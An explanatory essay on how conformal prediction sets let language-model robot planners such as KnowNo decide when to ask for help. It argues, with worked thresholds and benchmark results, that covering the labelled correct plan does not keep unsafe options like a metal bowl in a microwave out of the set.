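# Why a conformal prediction set that contains the correct plan does not make a robot safe

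## How a robot uses a conformal prediction set to decide when to ask

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language. A person says "place the bowl in the microwave", a large language model (a program trained to predict text) proposes a plan, and separate control software moves the arm. If there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, the instruction could mean either one, and metal in a microwave can damage the oven or start a fire. The language model may still score one plan well above the other for no good reason, and a robot that always carries out the top-scoring plan will never ask which bowl the person meant.

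Engineers use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide when such a robot should ask a person for help. The method uses labelled examples to set a threshold on the model's scores for candidate plans. The plans that pass the threshold form the *prediction set*, which is guaranteed to contain the plan labelled correct in at least a chosen share of cases, for example 85%. The robot carries out the plan if only one passes, and asks a person if several do.

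### From an instruction to five lettered options

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know", in *Robots That Ask For Help*. To their knowledge, they were the first to use conformal prediction for language-based planning. Most later work in this area starts from KnowNo.

KnowNo first prompts a language model to write four candidate plans for the robot's next step. The prompt contains a text description of what the robot sees, the person's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The examples steer the model towards plans that differ in meaning and not just in wording. The software then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the options before labelling them with letters, because language models tend to favour some letters over others.

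The fifth option is a catch-all, so one of the lettered options is always correct. Without it, all four guesses could miss what the person wanted, and no threshold could include the correct answer in the prediction set.

A second prompt shows the model the five options and asks for the correct one as a single letter. The software scores each option by the probability that the model would produce its letter next, regardless of which letter the model actually gives. It scores letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length, so a long correct plan can score lower than a short wrong one. When Ren and colleagues tried scoring whole sentences on instructions that were vague about number ("a few blocks"), the average prediction set grew from 2.17 options to 4.06, and the robot asked for help in every trial.

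The robot then removes the options that score below the threshold. If exactly one remains (a *single-option set*, or singleton in the papers), the robot carries it out without asking. Otherwise it asks a person, the *helper*, which of the remaining options is right. The helper picks the right option if it is there. If the right answer is "an option not listed here", the helper supplies the missing action. If the right option was removed, the helper stops the robot.

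### Setting the threshold

Whether the robot asks depends on the threshold, which is computed from a *calibration set* of N example scenarios. These come from the same source as the scenarios the robot will meet later, and a person, the *annotator*, has marked the correct option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step tasks.

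Write f(y) for the model's score for option y. For each calibration scenario the software computes

κ = 1 − f(correct plan),

which is small when the model favoured the correct plan and close to 1 when the model nearly ruled it out. Statisticians call κ a nonconformity score. The user also chooses a *target error rate*, ε, the share of cases in which the prediction set may miss the labelled plan. The software sorts the N values of κ and takes as its cut-off q̂ the empirical quantile at level

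⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ / N,

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". In plainer words, q̂ is the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest value of κ. In a new scenario the prediction set is then every option with

f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂.

With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, the product 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. So q̂ is the 341st smallest of the 400 calibration scores.

Suppose this 341st value is 0.80. An option then needs a score of at least 0.20 to stay in the prediction set. This value and the scores below are invented for illustration.

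| Option | Invented score | Stays in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| A) Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.46 | yes |
| B) Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.33 | yes |
| C) Put the plastic bowl on top of the microwave | 0.08 | no |
| D) An option not listed here | 0.07 | no |
| E) Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.06 | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks whether the person means the plastic bowl or the metal one. The real system's published example is similar. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues report scores of 0.44 for the plastic bowl and 0.41 for the metal one. Both are above the cutoff of 0.21, so the robot asks.

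Whether the robot asks depends on how the model did on the calibration examples as well as on the current scene. If the model had done better on those 400 examples, the 341st smallest calibration score might have been 0.60. In the same kitchen, with the same five model scores, an option would then need at least 0.40 to stay in the set. Only A would pass, and the robot would heat the plastic bowl without asking. Lowering ε from 15% to 5% also affects the decision, because it moves the cut-off from the 341st smallest calibration score to the 381st. That can only lower the model score an option needs to stay in the set, so more options stay and the robot asks more often.

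### Why the guarantee holds even when the scores are poor

The name for what the method promises is *coverage*: the prediction set contains the plan labelled correct. In symbols,

P(correct plan is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε.

We can prove little about language models in general, but we can prove this because the proof assumes almost nothing about the model.

Conformal prediction requires *exchangeability*. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if it was equally likely to occur in any order, as when the cases are drawn independently from one source. Suppose we had κ for the 400 calibration scenarios and could also compute it for one new scenario, using that scenario's correct plan. The robot cannot do this because it does not know the correct plan, but the argument only requires that the value exists. If the scenarios are exchangeable, the new value is equally likely to hold any rank among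 the 401 values.

The correct plan stays in the set exactly when its score is at least 1 − q̂, or equivalently, when the new κ is at most q̂. Since q̂ is the 341st smallest calibration value, this happens when the new value is among the 341 smallest of the 401 values, which has probability 341/401, or 85.04%. Using the 340th value would give 340/401, about 84.8%, which is just short of 85%, so the formula uses N+1 and rounds up. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

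The argument does not depend on a high score meaning that a plan is probably right. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves the result for any scoring function, including one that fits the data very badly, and for any number of calibration examples. A bad scoring function affects the size of the sets. In the extreme case, if a model gives every option in every scene a score of 0.2, then every κ is 0.8 and so is q̂. Every option enters the set, so coverage is perfect but the robot asks for help in every scene.

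Ren and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they replaced their usual model, Google's PaLM-2L, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for. On a set of kitchen tasks, the robot's plans were still correct 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L. By contrast, if a model's scores equalled the true probabilities, the sets would be the smallest on average that any method with the same coverage could produce.

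The guarantee holds for any model, but only if new scenes come from the same source as the calibration scenes and the labels mean what the user thinks they mean.

### One calibration set or many

The 85% in the rank argument is a *marginal* guarantee, which means it averages over random draws of both the new scenario and the calibration set. It applies to an engineer who collects 400 new labelled examples before every instruction. In practice, an engineer collects one calibration set, computes one threshold and uses it for months, so the robot's actual coverage may be above or below 85%. If the set happened to contain too many easy scenes, the threshold will be too strict, and the robot will leave the correct plan out of its prediction set more than 15% of the time for as long as it uses that threshold.

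A robot's long-run coverage varies with the calibration set it uses. If the scenarios are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues give its variance as roughly ε(1−ε)/(N+2). With N = 400 calibration examples and a target error rate of ε = 15%, the coverage has a mean just over 85% and a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. A little under half of all possible calibration sets would then give the robot coverage below 85%, and about one in twenty would give it coverage below 82%.

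KnowNo deals with this by aiming higher than it needs to. Besides ε, the user picks a small probability δ of having drawn a bad calibration set; Ren and colleagues use δ = 0.01. The software then calibrates with a stricter error rate, ε̂, in place of ε, and chooses it using the bound

coverage given this calibration set ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; N+1−v, v), with v = ⌊(N+1)ε̂⌋,

where the right-hand side is the value that a Beta variable with those two parameters falls below with probability δ, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean "round down". The bound holds for a share 1 − δ of calibration sets. The user wants the right-hand side to be at least 0.85. Putting in N = 400 and δ = 0.01 gives an ε̂ of about 0.11, and the cut-off moves from the 341st smallest score to the 357th. Average coverage rises to about 89%, and the robot asks somewhat more often. In exchange, the engineer can say of the one threshold actually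 installed that, unless a one-in-a-hundred accident happened during data collection, it covers the correct plan in at least 85% of future cases.

This *dataset-conditional* guarantee requires the scenarios to be independent draws from the same distribution, which is a stronger assumption than the exchangeability needed for the marginal guarantee. Both guarantees hold only on average over scenarios, so neither ensures 85% for microwaves or any other particular kind of scene.

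### From coverage to a completed task

Proposition 1 of Ren and colleagues uses coverage, which is a property of the prediction set, to derive a guarantee about task completion. Suppose the robot plans a single step and asks for help whenever the prediction set does not contain exactly one plan. Then, with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the robot completes a fraction of at least 1 − ε of new tasks from the same distribution.

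The proof goes by cases:

- The set contains only the correct plan. The robot carries it out.
- The set contains the correct plan and others. The helper picks the correct one, and the robot carries it out.
- The set does not contain the correct plan. The task fails.

Only the last case is a failure, and coverage limits its share to at most ε. For the second case, the proposition assumes accurate help, which means the helper always recognises and chooses the correct plan. Ren and colleagues state this assumption and list human error among the factors that future work should include in the calculation. They also assume that the text description of the scene is right and that the arm can do what the plan calls for.

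In the third case, the set may hold several wrong options, and an accurate helper will then stop the robot, which causes some delay but no damage. Or the set may hold one wrong option, and the robot will carry it out with nobody checking. Both outcomes count as failures to complete the task under the proposition, so a user who reads "at least 85% completion" cannot tell whether the other 15% consists of soup left cold or metal bowls put in the microwave.

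In a task with several steps, what the robot sees at each step depends on what it did earlier, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one example. The task's score is the lowest score that the model gave to the correct plan at any step, and the software computes the threshold from these task scores. At run time the robot applies this threshold at every step. If the correct plan's lowest score meets the threshold, all its scores do, so the guarantee covers the full sequence. When several plans are acceptable (someone asks for a soda, and there is a Coke and a Sprite), the software calibrates on the acceptable plan that the model scored highest, and the guarantee is that the set contains this plan.

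### What the 2023 experiments found

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to move coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were unclear in one of three ways: about attributes (calling a bowl a "receptacle"), about number ("a few blocks") or about position ("next to the green bowl", when the person had a particular side in mind). Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials for each method in each setting, with a target of 85% success.

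"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with five alternatives. One, called Simple Set, ranks the options and keeps adding them until their scores sum to the target, which amounts to assuming that the model's confidence is accurate. Another does the same with answers from 20 differently worded prompts, which takes 20 times as much computation. Two more ask the language model directly, either for a list of plausible options or for a verdict of "certain" or "uncertain", and the last never asks for help. KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target, and the other methods drifted further from it as the instructions became more ambiguous. KnowNo asked for help in 18% of trials with unclear attributes, 69% with unclear positions and 79% with unclear numbers, so its requests followed the ambiguity to a fair degree.

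KnowNo's main reported result is that it reduces human help by 10–24% compared with the baselines. The conference version gives 10–15% in its introduction and 10–24% in its conclusion. The 24% comes from comparing KnowNo with Simple Set at certain success levels in the more ambiguous scenes.

The saving in human help is the more informative of these two findings, since no theorem guarantees that a real language model's scores will be good enough to keep the sets small. Reaching 85% mainly confirms that the software works as the theorem predicts, because the test scenes came from the same templates as the calibration scenes and the simulated human always answered faithfully, so the theorem's conditions held by construction. Neither finding measures safety, since success meant only that the right object ended up in the right place, and a misplaced block on a simulated table harms nobody. Later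 tests used real robots, and a few of them included hazardous instructions such as the one about the bowl.

Later planners keep the basic scheme but try to ask fewer questions or extend it to new tasks. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) aims to reduce the number of questions by retraining the language model with a penalty that applies when the set includes another option beside the correct one. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) applies the threshold to movements sampled from the robot's controller, using a model that handles both images and text to score the predicted outcome of each. If only "none of the above" remains in the set, the robot requests a human correction to retrain the controller. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that navigate by camera and spoken or written directions, and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies it to translating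 instructions into temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and when. *CoFineLLM* and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* still calibrate against answers labelled correct in advance, so their guarantees, like KnowNo's, are only as informative as those labels.

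## Intended, permitted and safe: three meanings of a correct plan

An annotator labels a calibration example by marking one option as correct, and conformal prediction works the same way whatever the annotator meant by "correct". The word has at least three meanings here. The *intended plan* is the plan the user had in mind. A *compliant plan* is any plan that the wording of the instruction permits in the given scene. A *safe plan* is one whose execution does not cause the harms under consideration, such as a fire or a ruined oven.

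Ren and colleagues mostly focus on the user's intent. They describe the user's goal as a set of acceptable end states, which the instruction reveals only in part. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) record the user's intent for a scene, which is one plan, separately from the full list of valid options. They also added hazardous tasks to KnowNo's kitchen tests, and the last three rows below follow their examples. The soda request comes from Ren and colleagues.

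| Instruction | Available | Compliant plans | Safe ones among them | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me a soda" | Coke, Sprite | Coke, Sprite | both | ask, unless either will do |
| "Place the tray in the oven" | metal tray, plastic tray | either tray | metal | use the metal tray |
| "Bake some cookies" | glass, metal and plastic trays | any tray | glass, metal | ask: glass or metal? |
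| "Put the metal bowl in the microwave" | metal bowl | the metal bowl | none | refuse and explain |

None of the three properties implies another. Bringing a Sprite complies with the request for a soda and harms nobody, but someone who wanted the Coke did not intend it. Putting the plastic tray in the oven complies with "place the tray in the oven", but the tray will melt. When a user asks for the metal bowl to go in the microwave and means it, the plan is both intended and compliant but can still start a fire. Someone who misspeaks and says "top drawer" while thinking of the middle one intends a plan that does not comply. Leaving everything on the counter is safe in all four scenes but complies with none of the instructions.

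In the tray example, the annotator accounts for safety by guessing what the user intends, and marks the metal tray because a sensible user would not want melted plastic in the oven. Ren and colleagues treat the microwave the same way, assuming the person means the plastic bowl. Their kitchen tests draw equally from seven types of instruction, one of which they call "unsafe" ("Place the bowl on the stove, please"), so roughly one calibration example in seven has a label of this sort. The guess works as long as the plan the user wants is also the safe one. It does not help with the metal bowl, where the request itself is the hazard.

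### Unclear instructions and unknown dangers

A robot told to place the tray in the oven can be uncertain about which tray to use for two reasons. The instruction may fit several plans, in which case only the user can say which one was meant. Or the model may lack the information that plastic melts. Statisticians call uncertainty inherent in the situation *aleatoric* and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge *epistemic*.

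The size of the prediction set does not show whether the model is unsure what the user wants or unaware of a danger. Suppose a robot is choosing a tray to put in the oven, and an option needs a score of at least 0.20 to stay in the set (all the scores here are invented). A well-informed model might score a glass tray 0.45 and a metal tray 0.40. Both stay in the set, and the robot sensibly asks which one to use. If the choice is between plastic and metal, a model that has never learned that plastic melts might produce the same two scores. The robot would ask again, even though only the metal tray is safe. The same model might instead favour plastic for no good reason, scoring it 0.70 and metal 0.15. Only the plastic tray would then stay in the set, so the model would appear confident and the robot would put the tray in the oven without asking.

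A score of 0.45 for the metal tray could mean that 45% of people who say these words want the metal tray (aleatoric uncertainty), or that the model has little idea what belongs in an oven (epistemic uncertainty). *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers usually apply conformal prediction to classifiers that can express only the first kind. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026), a study of how to sort galaxies when experts disagree, makes the same point about sets built from a classifier's probabilities. It adds that set size is a coarse measure, because with K possible labels it can convey only K levels of uncertainty, which means five for KnowNo. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) gives an example of two inputs whose sets have the same size although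 the evidence against the competing labels is stronger for one of them.

Set size does carry some information about a model's ignorance. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) connects a model's epistemic uncertainty to the difference in set size between split and full conformal prediction. Split conformal prediction, which KnowNo uses, leaves the model fixed, while full conformal prediction refits it for each label that the new case might have. Refitting a large language model for each option in each scene is hardly practical, and a robot that runs only the split version cannot measure this difference.

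Another approach is to reword the instruction and see what changes. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, has a language model write several clarified versions of a question and then answer each version several times. If the answers differ between versions but agree within each one, the original question was ambiguous. "What is the capital of South Africa?" behaves like this, because the country has three capitals for three branches of government. If the answers differ even within one version, the model probably lacks knowledge. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, the split is

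H(answer | question) = H(answer | question, clarification) + I(answer; clarification | question),

where the last term measures how much the answer depends on the clarification. An engineer could use this to decide when a robot should ask the user and when it should look something up.

I doubt rewording would catch the mistake with the plastic tray, though. It separates two reasons why answers vary, but a model that does not know plastic melts may answer "the plastic tray" every time it is told to use it.

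A sensible-looking set also does not prove that the model excluded an unsafe option because it was unsafe. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a robot must choose a plastic, ceramic or melamine plate to warm food in a microwave. The model keeps plastic and ceramic and drops melamine, which should not go in a microwave, but its written explanation gives no reason for dropping it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, credits Liang and colleagues with separating ambiguity from difficulty as causes of uncertainty. Liang and colleagues, however, warn that their method cannot differentiate between types of uncertainty, and that using it in safety-critical systems could therefore lead to behaviour that is not safe enough.

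### The tempting argument from coverage to safety

It is easy to slide from "the set contains the correct plan" to "the robot is safe". Written out, the reasoning needs three premises:

- Coverage: the prediction set contains the correct plan.
- Safe labels: correct plans are safe.
- Faithful execution: the robot executes only the correct plan.

Therefore, the robot acts safely.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Conformal prediction supplies only the coverage premise, and only in a share 1 − ε of cases. Each of the following failures breaks a premise:

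- The set also holds an unsafe option, and the robot ends up executing it: faithful execution fails.
- The only option in the set is wrong: coverage fails, and nobody checks the plan.
- An annotator marks a dangerous plan as correct: safe labels fails.
- The helper picks the wrong option: faithful execution fails.
- Hazardous scenes are rare: coverage holds on average but may fail in most of those scenes.
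- The robot moves to a different kind of kitchen: coverage loses its proof.
- The arm drops the tray: faithful execution fails.
- The user asks for something dangerous and the label follows the request: safe labels fails.

The argument is appealing partly because the word "correct" can change meaning between premises. If it means "intended", the calibration labels can support coverage, but the metal bowl is a counterexample to the claim that correct plans are safe. If it means "compliant and safe", correct plans are safe by definition, but some instructions have no correct plan for the set to contain.

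The argument does leave something behind when the premises hold most of the time. Let u be the share of cases in which the labelled plan is unsafe, and h the share in which the set contains the labelled plan but the robot does something else. Every unsafe action then involves a missed label, an unsafe label or a departure from the label, so

P(unsafe action) ≤ ε + u + h.

If the labels, the helper and the arm are all perfect, u and h are zero and the bound is ε, which is 15% at the usual target. This is only an upper limit, because many wrong plans in a kitchen are harmless.

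Coverage requires the set to include one particular plan but allows any others alongside it. A safety guarantee would instead require containment, meaning that every plan in the set is acceptable. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) aims to build a set of decisions that, with high probability, are all feasible, for example a region in which every path avoids the obstacles. A robot can trivially achieve perfect coverage by keeping every option, and perfect containment by keeping none.

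### When several plans are acceptable

If either soda is acceptable, KnowNo calibrates on the one the model scored higher. KnowNo's Proposition 3 extends the usual coverage guarantee to β, the highest-scoring plan in Y, the set of acceptable plans in a scene.

This is enough to guarantee at least one acceptable plan in the set. The set keeps every option above a cut-off, so if β falls below the cut-off, every other acceptable plan does too. But the proposition covers only β. If the Coke scores 0.70, the Sprite 0.12 and the cut-off is 0.20, only the Coke stays in the set, and the robot brings it without mentioning the Sprite.

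Whether that is a good outcome depends on what the user meant. Liang and colleagues' dataset includes both "Bring me a cola", where Coke and Pepsi are equally acceptable, and "Bring me that soda", where the user has one drink in mind. The same two cans may fit both instructions, so only the annotator's label distinguishes the case where the robot may choose freely from the case where it may not.

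Suppose the robot has the metal and plastic trays, and an annotator accepts every compliant plan. If the model scores the plastic tray 0.70 and the metal one 0.12, then β is the plastic tray. The prediction set contains only the plastic tray, the robot melts it in the oven, and the case counts as a success under Proposition 3. If the annotator accepts only the metal tray, the same set counts as a miss. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so all the safety comes from which plans the annotator puts in Y.

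In tasks with several steps, the guarantee also depends on which option the helper chooses. Suppose the task is to pick up three blocks in any order. The acceptable sequences form a tree, and KnowNo calibrates only on the branch that follows the highest-scoring acceptable plan at each step. A helper who picks a different acceptable block sends the robot down a branch that the calibration did not cover. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options in order of score and ask the helper to choose the highest-ranked acceptable one. This is an odd request to make of someone with a preference, because a helper who chooses a glass tray over a higher-ranked metal one loses the guarantee even when both are safe.

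Liang and colleagues object that this approach still treats the options as mutually exclusive. They tried calibrating on whole lists of valid plans. Five options have 32 possible subsets, including the empty one. For each subset, the software prompts the model to judge whether the subset contains all the valid options and no invalid ones, scores the reply and keeps the subset if the score passes a threshold. This guarantees that the subsets kept include the exact list of valid plans in at least 1 − ε of cases. The robot acts without asking only if just one subset is kept and it contains exactly one plan.

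For the cookies, the right subset is {glass, metal}, which is what a robot needs to know to ask a good question. In practice, the method kept too many candidates. Liang and colleagues report very conservative results, less useful than those from the ordinary single-label method, and leave the problem to future work. Even the stronger guarantee would not exclude danger, because the method could keep {glass, metal, plastic} along with the right subset.

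### When no plan is acceptable

KnowNo's catch-all, "an option not listed here", helps when the model has left out a correct action, such as using the plastic bowl, but only if a correct action exists. If the user says "put the metal bowl in the microwave", no action is correct unless the user changes the request.

For their safety tests, Liang and colleagues add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to also select "an option not listed here" if the instruction is unsafe. In their published examples, one user wants to dry a shirt in the microwave and another wants to dry an iPad there. In both cases, the model picks this option and explains that the instruction is unsafe.

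This is better than having no way to refuse, but the catch-all then covers two situations that need different responses. If the model's list is missing the plan the user wants, the robot should ask what that is, but if the request is dangerous, asking invites the user to repeat it. The catch-all names no movement, so when it is the only option in the set, the robot can't follow the rule "carry out the only option left", and the designer has to add a rule for stopping or refusing. The catch-all also doesn't by itself remove a dangerous plan from the set. If the catch-all scores 0.50, the metal bowl scores 0.30 and the cut-off is 0.20, both stay in the set. Coverage holds because the catch-all is the labelled answer, but the robot still asks whether to microwave the metal bowl.

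The catch-all option can also inflate coverage. If a planner never listed a usable plan, "an option not listed here" would be the right label in every scene. If the model scored that option highly, the planner could reach 100% coverage without ever proposing anything a robot should do.

Several papers from 2026 study language models that answer open questions without a catch-all, and they treat the missing answer as a limit on coverage. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, draw a fixed number of answers from a model for each of n calibration questions and count the questions for which no answer is acceptable. Their *minimum achievable risk level* is

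α_l = (number of questions with no acceptable answer) / (n + 1).

If 80 of 400 calibration scenes had no acceptable plan among the candidates, this floor would be 80/401, or about 20%. A target error rate of 15% would then be unachievable, because even a set containing every candidate would miss too often. Li and colleagues tested five models on six datasets, usually with 20 sampled answers per question. Coverage typically fell short of its target when the target error rate was below the floor, and closely matched or exceeded it when the error rate was above the floor. Drawing more answers lowered the floor, with diminishing returns.

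Azizi tries to predict which questions will run into this limit, using a small classifier that estimates from the question, before the model answers, whether the right answer will be among the samples. Mean coverage was 0.74 for the questions that passed this check, compared with 0.65 overall. The classifier can be wrong, and if a share ρ of the questions it passes have no right answer among the samples, coverage for the questions that pass cannot exceed 1 − ρ.

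The other response is to let the system decline. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model output "I don't know" when its uncertainty about its own answer is above a set threshold. They give one guarantee on how often the model answers and another on how often it is right when it answers. The second guarantee is closer to what a robot's owner would want to know about the actions the robot takes without asking. With their method, the answers the model gave were right 75% of the time on average across six datasets.

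A planner that is wrong more often than its user will tolerate must decline some cases, whatever method it uses to choose them. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, cites a result by Kotte: if a model is wrong in a share μ of cases and the user will tolerate errors in only a share α of the answers it gives, a method that assumes nothing about the data must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the time. Even a perfect judge of the model's mistakes would have to withhold that many of them. In KnowNo's kitchen tests, the planner without help chose a correct plan 62% of the time, so μ was 0.38. To keep errors to 15% of the actions it takes on its own, such a planner must decline at least 0.23/0.85, or 27%, of cases.

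These methods were designed for cases where the model failed to find the right answer. More samples may turn up a missing option, such as the plastic bowl, but none will be a safe way to microwave the metal bowl as asked. The robot should decline, but a rule based on the model's confidence is unlikely to make it do so. The instruction is clear and one plan matches it word for word, so a model that does not recognise the danger will probably score that plan highly.

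## Unsafe options in a set that also contains the correct plan

A prediction set can contain both the correct plan and a dangerous one, and conformal prediction doesn't limit how often this happens. This is because q̂ depends only on κ = 1 − f(correct plan), calculated for the labelled plan in each calibration scenario. The model also scored four other options in each scenario, but none of those scores (1,600 across 400 scenarios) is used to calculate q̂.

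If a calibration scene has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl, and the model gives 0.46 to the plastic one, which the annotator marked as correct, then κ is 0.54. KnowNo's five scores add up to 1, so the other four options share the remaining 0.54 in any proportion. The metal bowl might get 0.02 or 0.50, and κ, q̂ and the coverage guarantee would be the same. A different model could score every unsafe option far higher, and only the other wrong options lower, without changing the threshold q̂.

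In a new scene, the software keeps every option with f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂, so it excludes an unsafe option only if that option scores below this cut-off. The way q̂ is chosen does not make that likely. Because the scores add up to 1, a cut-off of 0.40 allows at most two options and a cut-off of 0.20 allows at most five, but even a set of two can include the metal bowl.

Newer planners have the same gap. Wang and colleagues also calibrate on the correct action's score alone. Their penalty for extra options should reduce the number of unsafe ones, but it applies to harmless options, such as a second brand of soda, as well as unsafe ones, such as a tray that will melt. To limit unsafe options specifically, an engineer would have to label them in the calibration scenes and use their scores when setting the threshold.

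In their review *Conformal Prediction*, Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020) call a set that contains every option "absolutely reliable but not informative". For a robot, such a set is worse than uninformative, because a set of all five options has perfect coverage but includes every unsafe plan on the list. The review gives two main indicators of a method's performance: validity, which concerns how often the set misses the right answer, and efficiency, which concerns how small the set is. Neither measures what would happen if a robot carried out the extra options. If the plastic bowl is the labelled answer, {plastic, ceramic} and {plastic, metal} do equally well on both indicators.

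### More coverage can add a hazard

Someone worried about fires might ask for 95% coverage instead of 85%. With the same model and calibration set, this can add unsafe options to the prediction set but cannot remove any.

Lowering ε can only lower the cut-off 1 − q̂ or leave it unchanged. Every option that passed the old cut-off therefore passes the new one. Writing C(ε) for the prediction set in a given scene,

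C(ε₁) ⊇ C(ε₂) whenever ε₁ ≤ ε₂.

Statisticians call such sets *nested*, and the property isn't specific to KnowNo. Zeni and colleagues include nesting in the definition of a confidence predictor, the general class that includes conformal methods. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (2019) proves that every conformal prediction set has an equivalent nested form.

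Suppose a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" and means the ceramic bowl, but there is also a microwave-safe plastic bowl and a metal one. Say the cut-off is 0.20 at a target error rate of 15% and 0.10 at 5%. These cut-offs and the scores below are invented.

| Option | Invented score | Safe? | In the set at ε = 15%? | In the set at ε = 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic bowl in the microwave | 0.52 | yes | yes | yes |
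| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.24 | yes | yes | yes |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.13 | no | no | yes |
| An option not listed here | 0.07 | no action named | no | no |
| Ceramic bowl in the sink | 0.04 | yes | no | no |

At a target error rate of 15%, the robot asks whether the person wants the ceramic bowl or the plastic one, which is a good question. At 5%, it also offers the metal bowl. Both sets contain the correct plan, so both count as successes. The stricter target doesn't improve coverage in this scene, but it does in scenes where the correct plan scores between 0.10 and 0.20 and only the lower cut-off keeps it.

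If a user asks for 99.9% coverage with 400 calibration scenarios, the formula gives 401 × 0.999 = 400.6, which rounds up to 401, but there are only 400 values to choose from. The usual convention is then to keep every option, so the robot would list all five in every scene, however confident the model was.

Raising ε does not reliably solve the problem either, because it removes the lowest-scoring options first, regardless of how dangerous they are. In the table, it removes the metal bowl before the other two bowls because the model happened to score it lowest. If the model had scored the metal bowl 0.52 and the ceramic one 0.13, a higher cut-off would have removed the ceramic bowl and kept the metal one.

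Nesting holds only for sets built from the same scores, so a better model or prompt can raise coverage and remove unsafe options at the same time. Introspective planning, proposed by Liang and colleagues, tries to improve the scores in this way. They warn that if the underlying model reasons poorly, conformal prediction may keep its success rate high by returning a very broad set of options, including irrelevant or unsafe ones. Ren and colleagues had seen part of this trade-off in simulated tabletop tests. When they lowered ε from 0.25 to 0.01, the robot succeeded more often but asked for more help. The table held only blocks and bowls, so the tests showed little about danger.

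### The Safe Mobile Manipulation benchmark

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark called Safe Mobile Manipulation to measure how often unsafe options get into the set. They started from KnowNo's kitchen tasks and added objects that are safe in some places and not in others: trays, pans, bowls and plates of various materials, phones, laptops, clothes and books. They also added an oven, a deep fryer, a grill and a freezer to the kitchen. The 400 calibration scenarios and 200 test scenarios mix the new hazardous tasks with ordinary ones such as fetching a drink. The scenarios are text descriptions, and the researchers ran all their experiments on a laptop.

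They also assembled a separate collection of 200 safety-critical scenarios, of three types:

- The instruction is ambiguous until one considers safety, as with "place the bowl in the microwave" when one bowl is metal and the other plastic.
- The instruction remains ambiguous even after one considers safety, as when the bowls are stainless steel, plastic and ceramic.
- The instruction is clear but dangerous, as in "place a metal bowl in the microwave".

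Earlier tests counted a prediction set as a success if it contained what the user intended. Liang and colleagues point out that a robot asked for a soda could succeed with a set of Coke, Sprite and an apple. They added several measures, including the *unsafe contamination rate*, which is the share of prediction sets that include at least one potentially unsafe option. This rate doesn't depend on how many unsafe options a set contains, or on whether the robot would act on an unsafe option or ask about it. A separate measure, the *unsafe rate*, counts only cases in which the robot is certain and its chosen action is unsafe.

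A planner could in principle get a contamination rate of zero on all three types of safety-critical scenario. The first two types include a safe plan to keep, and the correct answer in the third is the catch-all option. So a planner on this benchmark does not have to choose between covering the correct answer and excluding unsafe options.

These are KnowNo's results with a success target of 85%:

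| Test | Language model | Correct plan in the set | Unsafe option in the set | Robot asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | GPT-4 Turbo | 84.5% | 7.0% | 77.5% |
| Main test | GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 12.0% | 94.0% |
| Safety-critical only | GPT-4 Turbo | 83.0% | 64.0% | 78.0% |

OpenAI released both models in 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current model would do. The comparisons between rows are more useful. The first two rows have the same coverage but different contamination, as one would expect if the threshold depends only on the correct plan's score. The weaker model spread its scores more widely, so the threshold had to admit more options to reach the same coverage. I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the difference, which is 24 contaminated sets against 14 out of 200.

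The third row shows what happened when Liang and colleagues tested only safety-critical scenarios. Coverage fell by 1.5 percentage points, contamination rose ninefold, and the robot asked for help almost exactly as often as before. Someone who monitored only the success rate and the number of questions would have seen no sign that the kitchen had become much more dangerous.

The third row also shows that unsafe options were often in the same sets as the correct plan. The two percentages add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the sets contained both. The main test does not show this, because all 14 sets with unsafe options could have been among the 15.5% that did not contain the correct plan.

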